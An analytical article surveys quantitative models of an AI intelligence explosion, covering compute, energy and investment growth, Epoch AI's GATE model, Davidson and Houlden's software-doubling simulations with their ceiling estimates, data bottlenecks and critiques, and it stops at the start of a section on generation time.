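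Nobody has measured m directly. The developers inferred it from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other skills, and took the spread of human taste from a survey of about a dozen people. It is also unclear whether taste can improve without chips. Researchers acquire it largely by seeing how experiments turn out, and what they learn goes out of date as models change. If AI has to learn taste the same way, a shortage of computing power for experiments would also slow the growth of taste, and m would depend on the input that taste is supposed to replace.

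## Chips, money, power and data

Better software gets more out of every chip, but it doesn't build chip factories or power stations, and it may not produce all the data that training needs. Takeoff models handle the supply of computing power in three ways. Some hold it constant. Others use an outside forecast, usually one in which growth slows. A few calculate it from how much investors choose to spend on chips, with a growing economy giving them more to spend.

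Modellers hold the number of chips fixed to be cautious, though nobody expects it to stay constant: if progress would accelerate without new chips, it should accelerate more easily with them. Eth and Davidson's threshold of r = 1 comes from a model with a fixed stock of chips, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also starts with a fixed stock before adding other inputs. The assumption is cautious only as a test of whether progress would accelerate, because progress that fizzles out on a fixed stock could still accelerate on a growing one. The AI Futures Project considers it an advantage of its own model that it includes new chips, which a model by Davidson and Houlden leaves out.

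### How fast the supply is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

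The largest sites have grown faster than the total. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power in a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing about 3.3-fold a year. It rose from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s that month to 300,000 by June 2025.

According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the largest technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the agency expected it to rise by 75% in 2026, to over $700 billion. Five more years at that pace would take it to more than $11 trillion in 2031, about a tenth of today's world output, which is the level at which the Full Takeoff Model caps spending on chips. Money may become tight well before then. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page showed the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet,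 Meta and Oracle on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. Beyond that point, companies have to draw on savings or raise money from investors, so the growth of computing power depends partly on investors' willingness to fund it.

Electricity use is growing more slowly than either chips or spending. The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, and that AI-focused centres will triple their consumption, which is growth of about 25% a year. For computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold a year at that rate, the computation done per unit of electricity would have to double every year. Otherwise, either computing power will grow more slowly or the IEA's projection is too low. The projection could well be too low, since AI-focused centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before.

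In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) slightly raised its forecast of data centres' electricity use in 2030, to 1,000 terawatt-hours. It also warned that shortages of advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment were limiting the industry's growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than local grids can supply. A renewable power plant takes one to five years to complete, about as long as some of the largest data centres, but transmission lines can take three to five times longer, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

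### What slower chip growth does to effective compute

If software progress stays the same, a slowdown in chips reduces only part of the growth in effective compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that the computation used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that software efficiency roughly triples each year. If computation grows 4.5-fold a year, effective compute grows about 13.5-fold (4.5 × 3).

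Training runs can grow faster than the world's supply of chips only by taking a larger share of it, which has to stop at some point. After that, they can grow only as fast as the supply, so 2.5-fold growth is a reasonable slowdown scenario even if nothing goes wrong in the chip industry.

The table shows how long effective compute takes to grow 10,000-fold, which is Davidson's best guess for the increase needed to go from 20% to full automation. In the middle columns, software efficiency keeps tripling every year. In the last two columns, its growth rate falls in proportion to the growth rate of computation, as it would if software progress came entirely from running experiments on chips. Neither case includes extra help from AI researchers.

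| Yearly growth in computation | Effective compute, steady software | Years to 10,000-fold | Effective compute, software slows too | Years to 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 13.5-fold | 3.5 | 13.5-fold | 3.5 |
| 2.5-fold | 7.5-fold | 4.6 | 4.9-fold | 5.8 |
| 1.5-fold | 4.5-fold | 6.1 | 2.0-fold | 13.1 |
| None | 3-fold | 8.4 | None | Never |

If software progress is steady, slowing from 4.5-fold to 2.5-fold growth adds about a year, and software alone would cover the whole distance in a little over eight years. If software progress depends on chips, a severe slowdown causes a much longer delay. How much a chip shortage would matter therefore also depends on the disputed question of whether labour can replace computation in research.

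### A forecast in which computing power slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts METR's time horizon, assuming that software depends entirely on chips. The time horizon is the length of software task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

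In their model, software efficiency follows the same law of motion as before, but the only research input is computation for experiments. Since labour plays no part, an explosion driven by software alone is impossible by assumption. Once growth settles down, software efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as computation. They start without any particular formula linking effective compute to the time horizon. But because computation and the time horizon have both grown at steady rates, they conclude that it is reasonable to treat the time horizon as a power of effective compute. If s is the exponent, then

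growth rate of time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of computation

Halving the growth of computation therefore halves the growth of the time horizon.

To check whether s is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. When they plotted time horizon against training computation on logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks. This rose to 95% after they adjusted for larger models having too little data for their size. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, and they did not consider two model families decisive evidence.

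They estimated future computation from OpenAI's press-reported spending projections up to 2030. Projected spending stays close to its historical trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. On this path, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 under simple extrapolation. The delay is seven years for AI that completes them 80% of the time. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown.

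The Llama and Qwen comparison supports a constant s, but it doesn't test the assumption that software progress depends only on chips. The historical record doesn't test it either. The time horizon and OpenAI's computation both grew at steady rates, but the number of researchers also grew quickly, so it is hard to tell which input was responsible. Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers in an appendix. If labour has a weight of one half, λ/β is 1 and the number of researchers keeps growing as fast as computation used to, halving the growth of computation cuts the growth of the time horizon by 37.5% rather than 50%. Help from AI researchers would shrink the delay further. They accept that their forecast holds only until a software explosion begins, if one does.

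The AI Futures Project also expects the growth of inputs to slow, as companies run into limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. In its model, this slowdown delays AGI, while AI's growing contribution to research brings it forward. Software accounts for more than half of the progress towards AGI in most of its simulations, so the results are less sensitive to a chip shortage.

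### GATE and the decision to invest

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) calculates the supply of chips instead of taking it from an outside forecast. In the model, a single planner runs the world economy and tries to maximise the value of household consumption over time. In each period the planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, AI chips, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides computation between training new models and running existing ones. More training computation lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest.

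In the Full Takeoff Model, spending speeds up once AI reaches a preset level of usefulness. GATE's planner foresees how much AI will eventually be worth, so heavy spending starts before AI has produced much.

The stock of computing power, Q, follows

dQ/dt = XH − 0.3Q

where X is yearly investment in chips and H is the computation that each dollar buys. The last term is depreciation, because about 30% of the stock fails or becomes obsolete each year. If X and H both stopped rising, the stock would level off at 3.3 years' worth of purchases. If X stayed flat while H improved by 30% a year, the stock would eventually grow by 30% a year too. Computing power can therefore grow faster than chips improve only as long as spending keeps rising.

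GATE also makes fast expansion expensive, to represent bottlenecks in the supply chain such as the 1.6 to 2.2 years it takes to build a chip factory. The formula for the total cost is

cost of expansion = Q/(χaH) × [(1 + aXH/Q)^χ − 1]

where a sets the scale of the extra costs and χ sets how steeply they rise. Epoch AI uses values of χ above 2. As an illustration, let a be 1 and χ be 3. Adding half the existing stock in a year then costs 1.6 times the normal price per chip on average. Adding as much again as the existing stock costs 2.3 times the normal price, and adding three times the stock costs seven times.

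Software research in GATE follows the law of motion, but the input is money rather than researchers. Better software therefore increases research only by making the world richer, so that the planner has more to spend. GATE leaves out the fastest feedback loop, in which better software adds AI researchers directly, as it does in Eth and Davidson's model. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, point out that software in GATE could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the economy also grew by about 1,000%.

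### What GATE predicts

Even without that loop, GATE produces very fast growth. Epoch AI reported in March 2025, when it announced *GATE*, that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. Under conservative assumptions, the world builds enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Economic growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE reaches AGI in 2034 under its median settings.

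Potlogea and Ho found that growth could exceed 20% a year once AI had automated only 30% of tasks, even though the model's default settings make tasks fairly poor substitutes for one another. Growth above 30% a year required AI to automate roughly 50–70% of tasks.

The default run also put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, and predicted growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely. The planner spends so much because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. Much of that would go to AI under full automation, so bringing full automation forward by even a few years is worth trillions.

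They tried three additions that might make the results less extreme:

- Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less in it.
- Investors are uncertain about how far automation can go. In the simulations, they gave even odds to AI reaching full automation or never getting beyond 30% of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

With all three switched on, growth still reached 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation. Adding the first hardly changed modelled investment in 2025, but adding uncertainty as well cut it from 24% of world output to about 15%. The IEA puts investment by the largest technology companies in 2026 at just over $700 billion, which is less than 1% of world output.

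GATE uses a planner's investment decisions instead of an outside forecast, but those decisions match real investors' behavior poorly. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, or that investors may see something the model gets wrong. They list taxes, regulation, the cost of automating physical work and caution among the possible reasons for the gap. The model assumes that AI without robots can do every task, which would make early investment look much too attractive. In its documentation, Epoch AI advises users to draw qualitative lessons from GATE and does not present its outputs as Epoch's own forecasts.

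GATE includes no scientific progress outside AI. Models in which growth comes only from accumulating capital and AI workers often predict that economic growth will plateau after full automation, meaning that output keeps rising but its growth rate stops increasing. Epoch AI lists adding wider scientific progress as future work, partly to test whether the plateau would remain.

### The loop through money

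*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds money to the feedback loop without a planner. Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors draw each quantity as a point on a diagram, with arrows to the quantities it affects. An arrow's strength is the percentage change in the quantity it points to when the quantity it starts from rises by 1%. Multiplying the strengths around a loop, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find, shows how much of an initial improvement the loop feeds back. Progress accelerates on its own if the results for all the loops add up to more than 1.

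With chips fixed, the only feedback loop is better AI doing better research. The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining results from many benchmarks, and raising it by one point takes about 15% more effective compute. If returns to research are about 1, as estimated, each point has to raise research productivity by at least 15% to keep progress accelerating. The actual gain per point since coding agents arrived is roughly estimated at 9%, though it has been rising.

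A company with better models can also earn or raise more money, and then buy more chips. At 9%, the research loop has a strength of about 0.09 × 6.5, or 0.6, so the loops through money would have to add about 0.4 for progress to accelerate. If two-thirds of research spending goes on computation and chips for every purpose grow in line with the budget, then under the paper's formula that would take a budget increase of only about 4% for each extra point on the index.

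That bar may be higher than it looks, because it assumes that a bigger budget buys proportionally more chips at the same price. GATE's adjustment costs and the shortages the IEA describes both suggest otherwise. Budgets are also hard to tie to capability. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but they pay for most of their spending with outside investment, which depends on what investors expect. AI's effect on the wider economy is even harder to find. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited in the paper, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The paper predicts that loops through the wider economy will be slower than the one through research.

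Even inside a company, chips have competing uses, because a chip running an AI researcher is unavailable for an experiment. The paper quotes OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Data and checkable tasks

Training also requires data, and increasingly it requires tasks whose results a computer can check. GATE leaves data out, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this could make the model's automation dates too early. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes data as an input to capability but found very few estimates of how much AI companies spend on it. It lists the effect of data on capability among the quantities that researchers still need to estimate.

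Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, argues that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion from the start, because AI must first learn to do AI research. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports his view that much of what researchers and engineers know exists only in their heads or depends on studies nobody has run. Even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and described their work, Reed expects that recording enough data would take months, that the first attempt to train on it would fail, and that learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. He thinks such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

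People who make training data also report limits. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds reinforcement-learning environments, simulated settings where AI practises tasks and receives a score. Some of these environments train AI to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the AI reads. Designing them requires expert security testers, who are in limited supply. McIntyre says that scaling up too quickly produces "slop".

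The usual reply is that AI can make its own data wherever answers are easy to check. It can write many maths problems, solve them and keep the solutions that pass. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Code is also easy to test, and AI companies already employ the experts they need, so AI research may be among the easiest kinds of work to generate data for. The publication Transformer estimates that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and some people guess that the companies use around 20% of their computation to generate data.

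For work that is harder to check, Davidson expects better learning algorithms to reduce the need for data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed, so he argues that much more efficient learning must be possible. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the teenager has already spent about sixteen years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. It also doesn't show how long AI researchers would take to find such an algorithm. AlphaZero had a perfect simulation of its task and a clear way to tell who had won, which a lawyer or a factory manager does not have. Where AI understands a real-world setting poorly, the data it generates about that setting will be poor too.

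Better algorithms may already be easing the data shortage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an argument by Anson Ho and colleagues that most algorithmic progress helps models learn more from the same data. If so, data need not become a bottleneck. The paper also considers the possibility that AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, while progress on broader economic work lags for lack of data. AI research could then accelerate without a matching acceleration in the economy, which would not produce the extra output expected to pay for more chips.

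The AI Futures Project does not model data separately. It implicitly assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, and acknowledges that in practice data could hold AI back more or less than that. Eli Lifland guessed that modelling data properly would lengthen timelines a bit, at least where synthetic data is hard to rely on. He adjusted the model's median forecast from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for data bottlenecks and unknown errors in the model.

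## Upper limits and how models build them in

Scarce chips, power and data slow AI progress, but in the standard equations software still improves without limit, whether r is above or below 1. Real software cannot do this, because no algorithm will make a pocket calculator perform as well as a top expert. A modeller who wants progress to level off has to add a ceiling to the equations.

Ord traces the missing ceiling to the form of the equations. In the law of motion, β (how fast ideas get harder to find) has the same value at every level of software. Each doubling is harder than the last by the same proportion, whether software is a million times better than today's or a million times worse. Ord's remedy is a damping term:

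dA/dt = f(A) − g(A)

Here f drives growth and g slows it, as in the logistic curve, until g equals f and growth stops. The slowing could come from running out of room for improvement as a system nears perfection. It could also come from the strain of increasing size and complexity, which might stop growth long before perfection.

### Letting the returns fall

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, keep the law of motion and lower r instead. Their simulation starts from the scenario in Forethought's interviews, with 30 AI copies of every researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold the number of chips fixed and count progress in doublings of software. A doubling is any improvement that is as useful as being able to run twice as many copies. The simulation repeats three steps:

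1. Double the software and add the current doubling time to the clock.
2. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(λα(1/r − 1)), which is below 1 when r is above 1.
3. Subtract a fixed amount from r.

The fixed amount is the starting value of r divided by the number of doublings between the starting point and the ceiling, so r reaches zero exactly at the ceiling. The Full Takeoff Model lowers its software returns in the same way. Four inputs determine everything else:

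| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of extra parallel labour, λα | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Surveys and interviews with AI researchers implied initial speed-ups of 10, 21 and 28. A formula gave 15 by multiplying the effect of having 30 times as many researchers (30^0.3, or 2.8) by the effect of thinking 30 times as fast (30^0.5, or 5.5). Faster thinking has the larger effect because it avoids the penalty for parallel work. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have made the easiest improvements. They knew of no good evidence for λα.

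They started with the image-recognition estimate of r, which was 1.4. Like Eth and Davidson, they then adjusted the estimate by judgement, which brought it to 1.7. Finally, they lowered r to account for the ceiling. If software is ten orders of magnitude from its limit, r falls by 0.17 with each order of magnitude of progress. They expected about three orders of magnitude by 2030, which lowers r by almost a third, to 1.2, before the simulation begins.

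### A worked case

Suppose r starts at 1.2, λα is 0.3, the initial speed-up is 8 and the ceiling is 40 doublings away. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. Each doubling lowers r by 1.2/40 = 0.03, so r is 1.02 after six doublings and 0.99 after seven.

| Doublings completed | r | Time for the next doubling | Time elapsed |
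|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 0 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 10.4 days | 1.1 months |
| 7 | 0.99 | 9.9 days | 2.4 months |
| 14 | 0.78 | 11.7 days | 4.8 months |
| 20 | 0.60 | 20 days | 7.6 months |
| 24 | 0.48 | 39 days | 11 months |
| 28 | 0.36 | 3.8 months | 19 months |
| 30 | 0.30 | 8.5 months | 2.3 years |
| 35 | 0.15 | 22 years | 19 years |

Growth is fastest during the eighth doubling, which takes only 13% less time than the first. By then software is 128 times better than at the start. The first year brings almost 25 doublings, an improvement of about 30 million times, and most of them come after this peak. Doublings start to get longer when r falls below 1, but the ninth takes only 0.2% longer than the eighth. Software keeps doubling faster than it did before automation until the 28th doubling, a year and a half in.

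The slowdown then becomes severe. The 31st doubling takes eight and a half months, the 36th takes 22 years, and the 40th would take about 70,000 years. Software therefore effectively levels off at about a thousandth of its stated ceiling.

This long slowdown depends on the rule that r falls steadily, which the paper says "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might worsen much sooner, for example if large improvements take huge experiments that nobody has the chips to run, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limit. In the worked case, 37 doublings take eight months if r stays at 1.2 until then, and about 110 years if r falls steadily.

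Ord's damping term behaves more like the second possibility. One of his versions sets g to f²/K. With the worked case's values, the percentage growth rate then keeps rising until software reaches about 5% of its ceiling, some four doublings below it. In Davidson and Houlden's version, the growth rate peaks when software is at about a ten-billionth of its ceiling. Models with the same ceiling can therefore give very different predictions of how fast software approaches it.

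### How far away is the ceiling?

Davidson and Houlden estimated the distance to the upper limit in two parts, starting with the gap between AI training and human learning. They assumed that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that a person learns for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, so human learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. If the first AI to automate all AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, and each operation is as useful as one in an expert's brain, its training is four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. They allowed a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

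The second part is how far human learning is from the best possible, and this is mostly guesswork. The estimate multiplies several factors:

- The brain sees very little data for its size. Under a scaling rule for language models, known as Chinchilla after a DeepMind model, training works best with about 20 pieces of text data per parameter. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ data points, counting one per second. If the same rule applied to brains, a well-proportioned system could match one with about 30,000 times less computation. Davidson and Houlden used a range of 10 to 100,000 because the brain may follow a different rule.
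- People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and their learning material could be better. The paper put the gain from better material alone at between 3-fold and 300-fold.
- Some people learn much more efficiently than others. By a rough calculation, 100 extra IQ points are worth about ten times the computation.
- Evolution had to build brains that satisfy biological constraints, and people have to coordinate through language.
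- There may be fundamental improvements that nobody has thought of, for which the paper allowed another 3-fold to 30-fold.

The low ends of these ranges multiply to about four orders of magnitude and the high ends to 14. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper total to ten because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the factors might count the same gain twice. Adding the two parts gives six to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as six to 16 years of progress at that pace.

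Some of the factors are better supported than others. The paper gives reasoning for the brain's lack of data and for the variation between people, even if the inputs are rough. For several of the others, Davidson asked people with relevant expertise to guess. The total also depends on the starting point. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumed that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, ten times as much as Davidson and Houlden's AI. That widens the gap to human learning from four to five orders of magnitude. Adding the same second part gives a total of nine to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

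Past progress is little help in estimating the upper limit. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and it found no larger gains for any other level of performance. Davidson and Houlden cite this as a reason to doubt that ten more orders of magnitude are possible. But these figures measure how little computation developers need to repeat an old result, while the upper limit concerns how much more they can do with the same computation. The computation needed for a given result can only fall so far, since nobody could train a general intelligence with the computation GPT-4 uses to produce one word. Davidson accepted that this weakens the historical argument.

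### What the simulations found

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, with each input drawn from its range. They report the chance that software alone produces several years' worth of AI progress in a short time. A year's worth is the progress that software and chips together produce in a year at the recent rate. They assume that each has contributed half, so three years of AI progress from software alone requires six years of software progress.

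The third column below shows how often the same draws would give the same amount of progress if software kept improving at its initial speed, with no feedback loop and no ceiling. The initial speed-up is drawn evenly across doublings, so a value between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. It exceeds 6 about 60% of the time and 20 about 17% of the time.

| AI progress from software alone | Share of simulations | Share if software kept its initial speed |
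|---|---|---|
| 3 or more years' worth within one year | 57% | 60% |
| 3 or more years' worth within four months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 or more years' worth within one year | 18% | 17% |
| 10 or more years' worth within four months | 12% | 0% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to 60% and 20%, and both are almost the same with and without the feedback loop. Over a full year, the acceleration in some runs and the slowdown in others roughly cancel, so the result depends mainly on the initial speed-up. The loop matters much more over four months, because it concentrates progress in bursts.

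It took three years to go from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three to reach o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of 2025. At the recent rate, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years. Davidson and Houlden expect AI progress, averaged over a year, to be more than three times as fast as it has been recently, and possibly more than ten times. They think a thirtyfold speed-up would require a new paradigm, because in the current one it would require the upper limit on effective compute to be some 30 orders of magnitude away. About a fifth of their simulations show faster progress than the median scenario in *AI 2027*.

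A footnote in the paper conflicts with its results. With software doubling every three months, ten years of AI progress is 80 doublings. But the footnote converts the distance to the ceiling at four doublings a year, so even a ceiling 16 years away would be only 64 doublings off. No run could then contain ten years of progress, yet 18% of them did. The four doublings are probably doublings of effective compute. The paper counts each doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of software, because better training makes AI more capable as well as more efficient.

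On that reading, the median ceiling is about 88 software doublings away rather than 44. In the worked case, moving the ceiling from 40 doublings to 88 moves the peak from the eighth doubling to the sixteenth. The first year then brings about 35 doublings instead of 25, or more than four years of AI progress instead of three. Although the ceiling is more than twice as many doublings away, the first year's progress increases by less than half, so the one-year forecast is not very sensitive to the ceiling.

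A ceiling's position matters more when progress starts earlier or lasts longer. Davidson and Houlden also simulated a version in which AI's contribution to research builds up over five years, with r starting at 1.7 and a ceiling 9 to 19 years away. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%, while the chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed, at 59%.

### Which ceiling?

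Software running on a fixed number of chips has one kind of ceiling. Ord lists several others, and an intelligence explosion would stop at whichever it reached first:

- Intelligence itself may have a limit. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose an unfair game, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead.
- Physical resources limit how much thinking anyone can pay for. The solar system has one star, and any expansion beyond it would be slow.
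- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may also fall far short of the best possible algorithm.
- Training data may lack information about many skills, especially those that people cannot put into words, so AI could be very intelligent and still bad at them.
- Progress may stall before any of these because of weaknesses in the AI that began the process.

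Forethought made rough estimates of the physical limits on chips' energy efficiency. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Epoch AI estimates that current chip technology could improve about 200-fold, or two orders of magnitude. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. If each FLOP erases about ten bits, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about six and a half orders of magnitude above today's chips. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go further.

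The number of chips could also grow a lot. AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, so their share could rise about a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the available energy about 3,000-fold. Together these would allow roughly five orders of magnitude more chips, and capturing all of the sun's output would add another nine.

| What AI improves | Room for growth in effective compute, in orders of magnitude |
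|---|---|
| Software only | about 12 |
| Software and chip technology | about 18 |
| Software, chip technology and chip production on Earth | about 23 |
| The same, with all of the sun's energy | about 32 |

These figures come from what Forethought called a rough research note, which set aside regulation and other human constraints that could slow progress much earlier. The estimates suggest that a software explosion would reach limits in algorithms or data before physical ones, since it would run on a fixed stock of chips and use no extra energy.

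The AI Futures Model uses the first kind of ceiling on Ord's list. In its final stage, progress levels off at the limits of intelligence. According to the AI Futures Project, these limits slow the climb to superintelligence somewhat, but usually not by much. The developers leave these limits out when they calculate whether improvements in research taste alone would make doublings faster, so the share of simulations in which this happened, 38%, does not account for a ceiling.

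Ord warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence, and then describing the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. If progress stops at some lower ceiling, explosions that start from different AI systems could end at different levels. Other limits, such as the minimum time needed to build and train a new system, would affect the speed of progress but not its final level.

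### Caps in the Bio Anchors report

Forecasters included upper limits in their models before they added the feedback loop. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *biological anchors* report, from which Davidson took his starting point for the training requirement, also forecast when somebody would be able to afford the computation, with a median date of 2050.

Cotra's report capped all three trends it extrapolated. Spending on a training run could rise only to about 1% of GDP, computation per dollar improved for decades and then levelled off, and better algorithms could reduce the training requirement only by a limited amount. These caps mattered more in its forecast than they would in a forecast for the next five years, because some of its comparisons, such as the comparison with all of evolution, required far more computation than anyone could buy for decades.

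Bio Anchors had no feedback loop from better AI to faster research, so its trends did not accelerate. Each grew at a roughly steady rate and then flattened, so Bio Anchors comes closer than most later takeoff models to building an S-curve directly into its formulas. The Full Takeoff Model kept similar caps and added the feedback loop.

### Does an explosion stop after one order of magnitude?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue from American factory data that a shortage of experiments would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved even tenfold. If they are right, the explosion would end long before it neared any limit on software.

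If their argument is put in Davidson and Houlden's terms, 900 times the labour gives 4.8 times the research input at the factory elasticity of 0.71. With Davidson and Houlden's own λ of 0.6, that makes software progress about 2.6 times as fast, rather than eight times. After that, extra AI researchers add almost nothing, and ideas keep getting harder to find, so each doubling takes almost 20% longer than the one before.

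Software then doubles a little over six times in the first year, compared with four times at the recent rate and 25 in the worked case. The speed-up is gone after about six doublings. If one doubling of training efficiency equals two doublings of software, six software doublings are an eightfold gain in training efficiency. This agrees with Erdil and Barnett's claim that the explosion would last less than one order of magnitude.

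Of the software fields they studied, AI has had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, each increasing three to four times a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though they admit it does not show whether researchers could replace experiments. They also point out that programmers have been automating parts of their own work for decades, with better libraries and recently with AI, and scientific progress has not exploded. Most takeoff models also predict a long period of partial automation without an explosion, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

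Davidson and Houlden expect the explosion to last for several orders of magnitude. They allow for scarce computing power by reducing r, from 4 to 3 for the missing growth in experiments and from 3 to 1.7 for the fixed scale of the hardware. Their formula still assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, which they call an important assumption. A lower r weakens the loop but does not limit how much extra labour can help. If Erdil and Barnett are right about the elasticity, no value of r in the simulation reproduces the result they expect, because the initial speed-up would also be too high.

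Erdil and Barnett consider a software explosion unlikely by default but do not rule it out. They call their evidence low quality and accept that labour might easily replace computing power in AI research. They also cite an earlier Epoch analysis, which found that a software explosion would be about as likely as not if research effort were the only input. They disagree with Davidson and Houlden about how soon experiments become the bottleneck, but do not argue that software is close to its limit.

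### Do the forecasts look more precise than they are?

One critic of Davidson and Houlden's paper thought it was more detailed than knowledge of the inputs justified. The paper estimated that unknown improvements to the brain's learning algorithm would bring a 3-fold to 30-fold gain. The critic asked why the gain should not be 300-fold or three million-fold, since known physical limits hardly constrain it. The critic also worried that people who skimmed the paper would see a simulation and dozens of pages of estimates and assume that strong evidence supported the headline numbers.

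Davidson answered that the model is four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it approaches each input from several directions. Writing the assumptions as code lets other people see them, change them and find out what follows. He had rounded the results to one significant figure, and the paper says that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". But he agreed that the estimate for unknown improvements was especially poorly grounded, and that the uncertainty about the ceiling was much wider than the range in the simulation. He also removed the word "exactly" from a description of the paper as forecasting how big an explosion would be.

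Davidson reran the model after raising the upper estimate of how far the best possible learning is beyond the brain from ten orders of magnitude to 16. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly moved. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, from roughly 15%, and the chance of 15 years' progress in four months rose from about zero to about 10%. The poorly known ceiling therefore has little effect on the forecast of a moderately large explosion, but it largely determines the chance of an enormous one. The forecast of a moderate explosion is weakly supported for a different reason. It depends on the initial speed-up, and two of the estimates for that come from interviews with five researchers.

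Other readers objected to using a single number for software, because it combines training that takes less compute, faster running and better answers, which may have different limits. The number also includes gains from data. Much of the progress up to 2025 came from training on text that people had already written, and AI researchers cannot discover another supply as large as the internet. Davidson called the treatment of data one of the biggest weaknesses of his model and of most work on the subject. He thought that AI might do better by writing training material for the skills that most need improving, since internet text teaches real-world tasks poorly. If making that material takes up a growing share of a fixed stock of chips, r would fall faster than the model assumes, and data would cause software to level off well below the limits of algorithms.

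## How long each round of improvement takes

Most of the growth equations in takeoff models assume that AI researchers improve as soon as the software they run on does. In practice, a company has to find an improvement, build it into a new system, train and test that system, and put it to work on the next one.

Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel 30 metres, so at that distance the volume rises in steps of that length. The steps are too short to hear, and a continuous equation describes the growth well enough. In AI development a step can last months or years, which changes what the equations predict.

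### When growth reaches infinity

Ord uses "generation time" to mean how long one trip round the feedback loop takes, a term already used for populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

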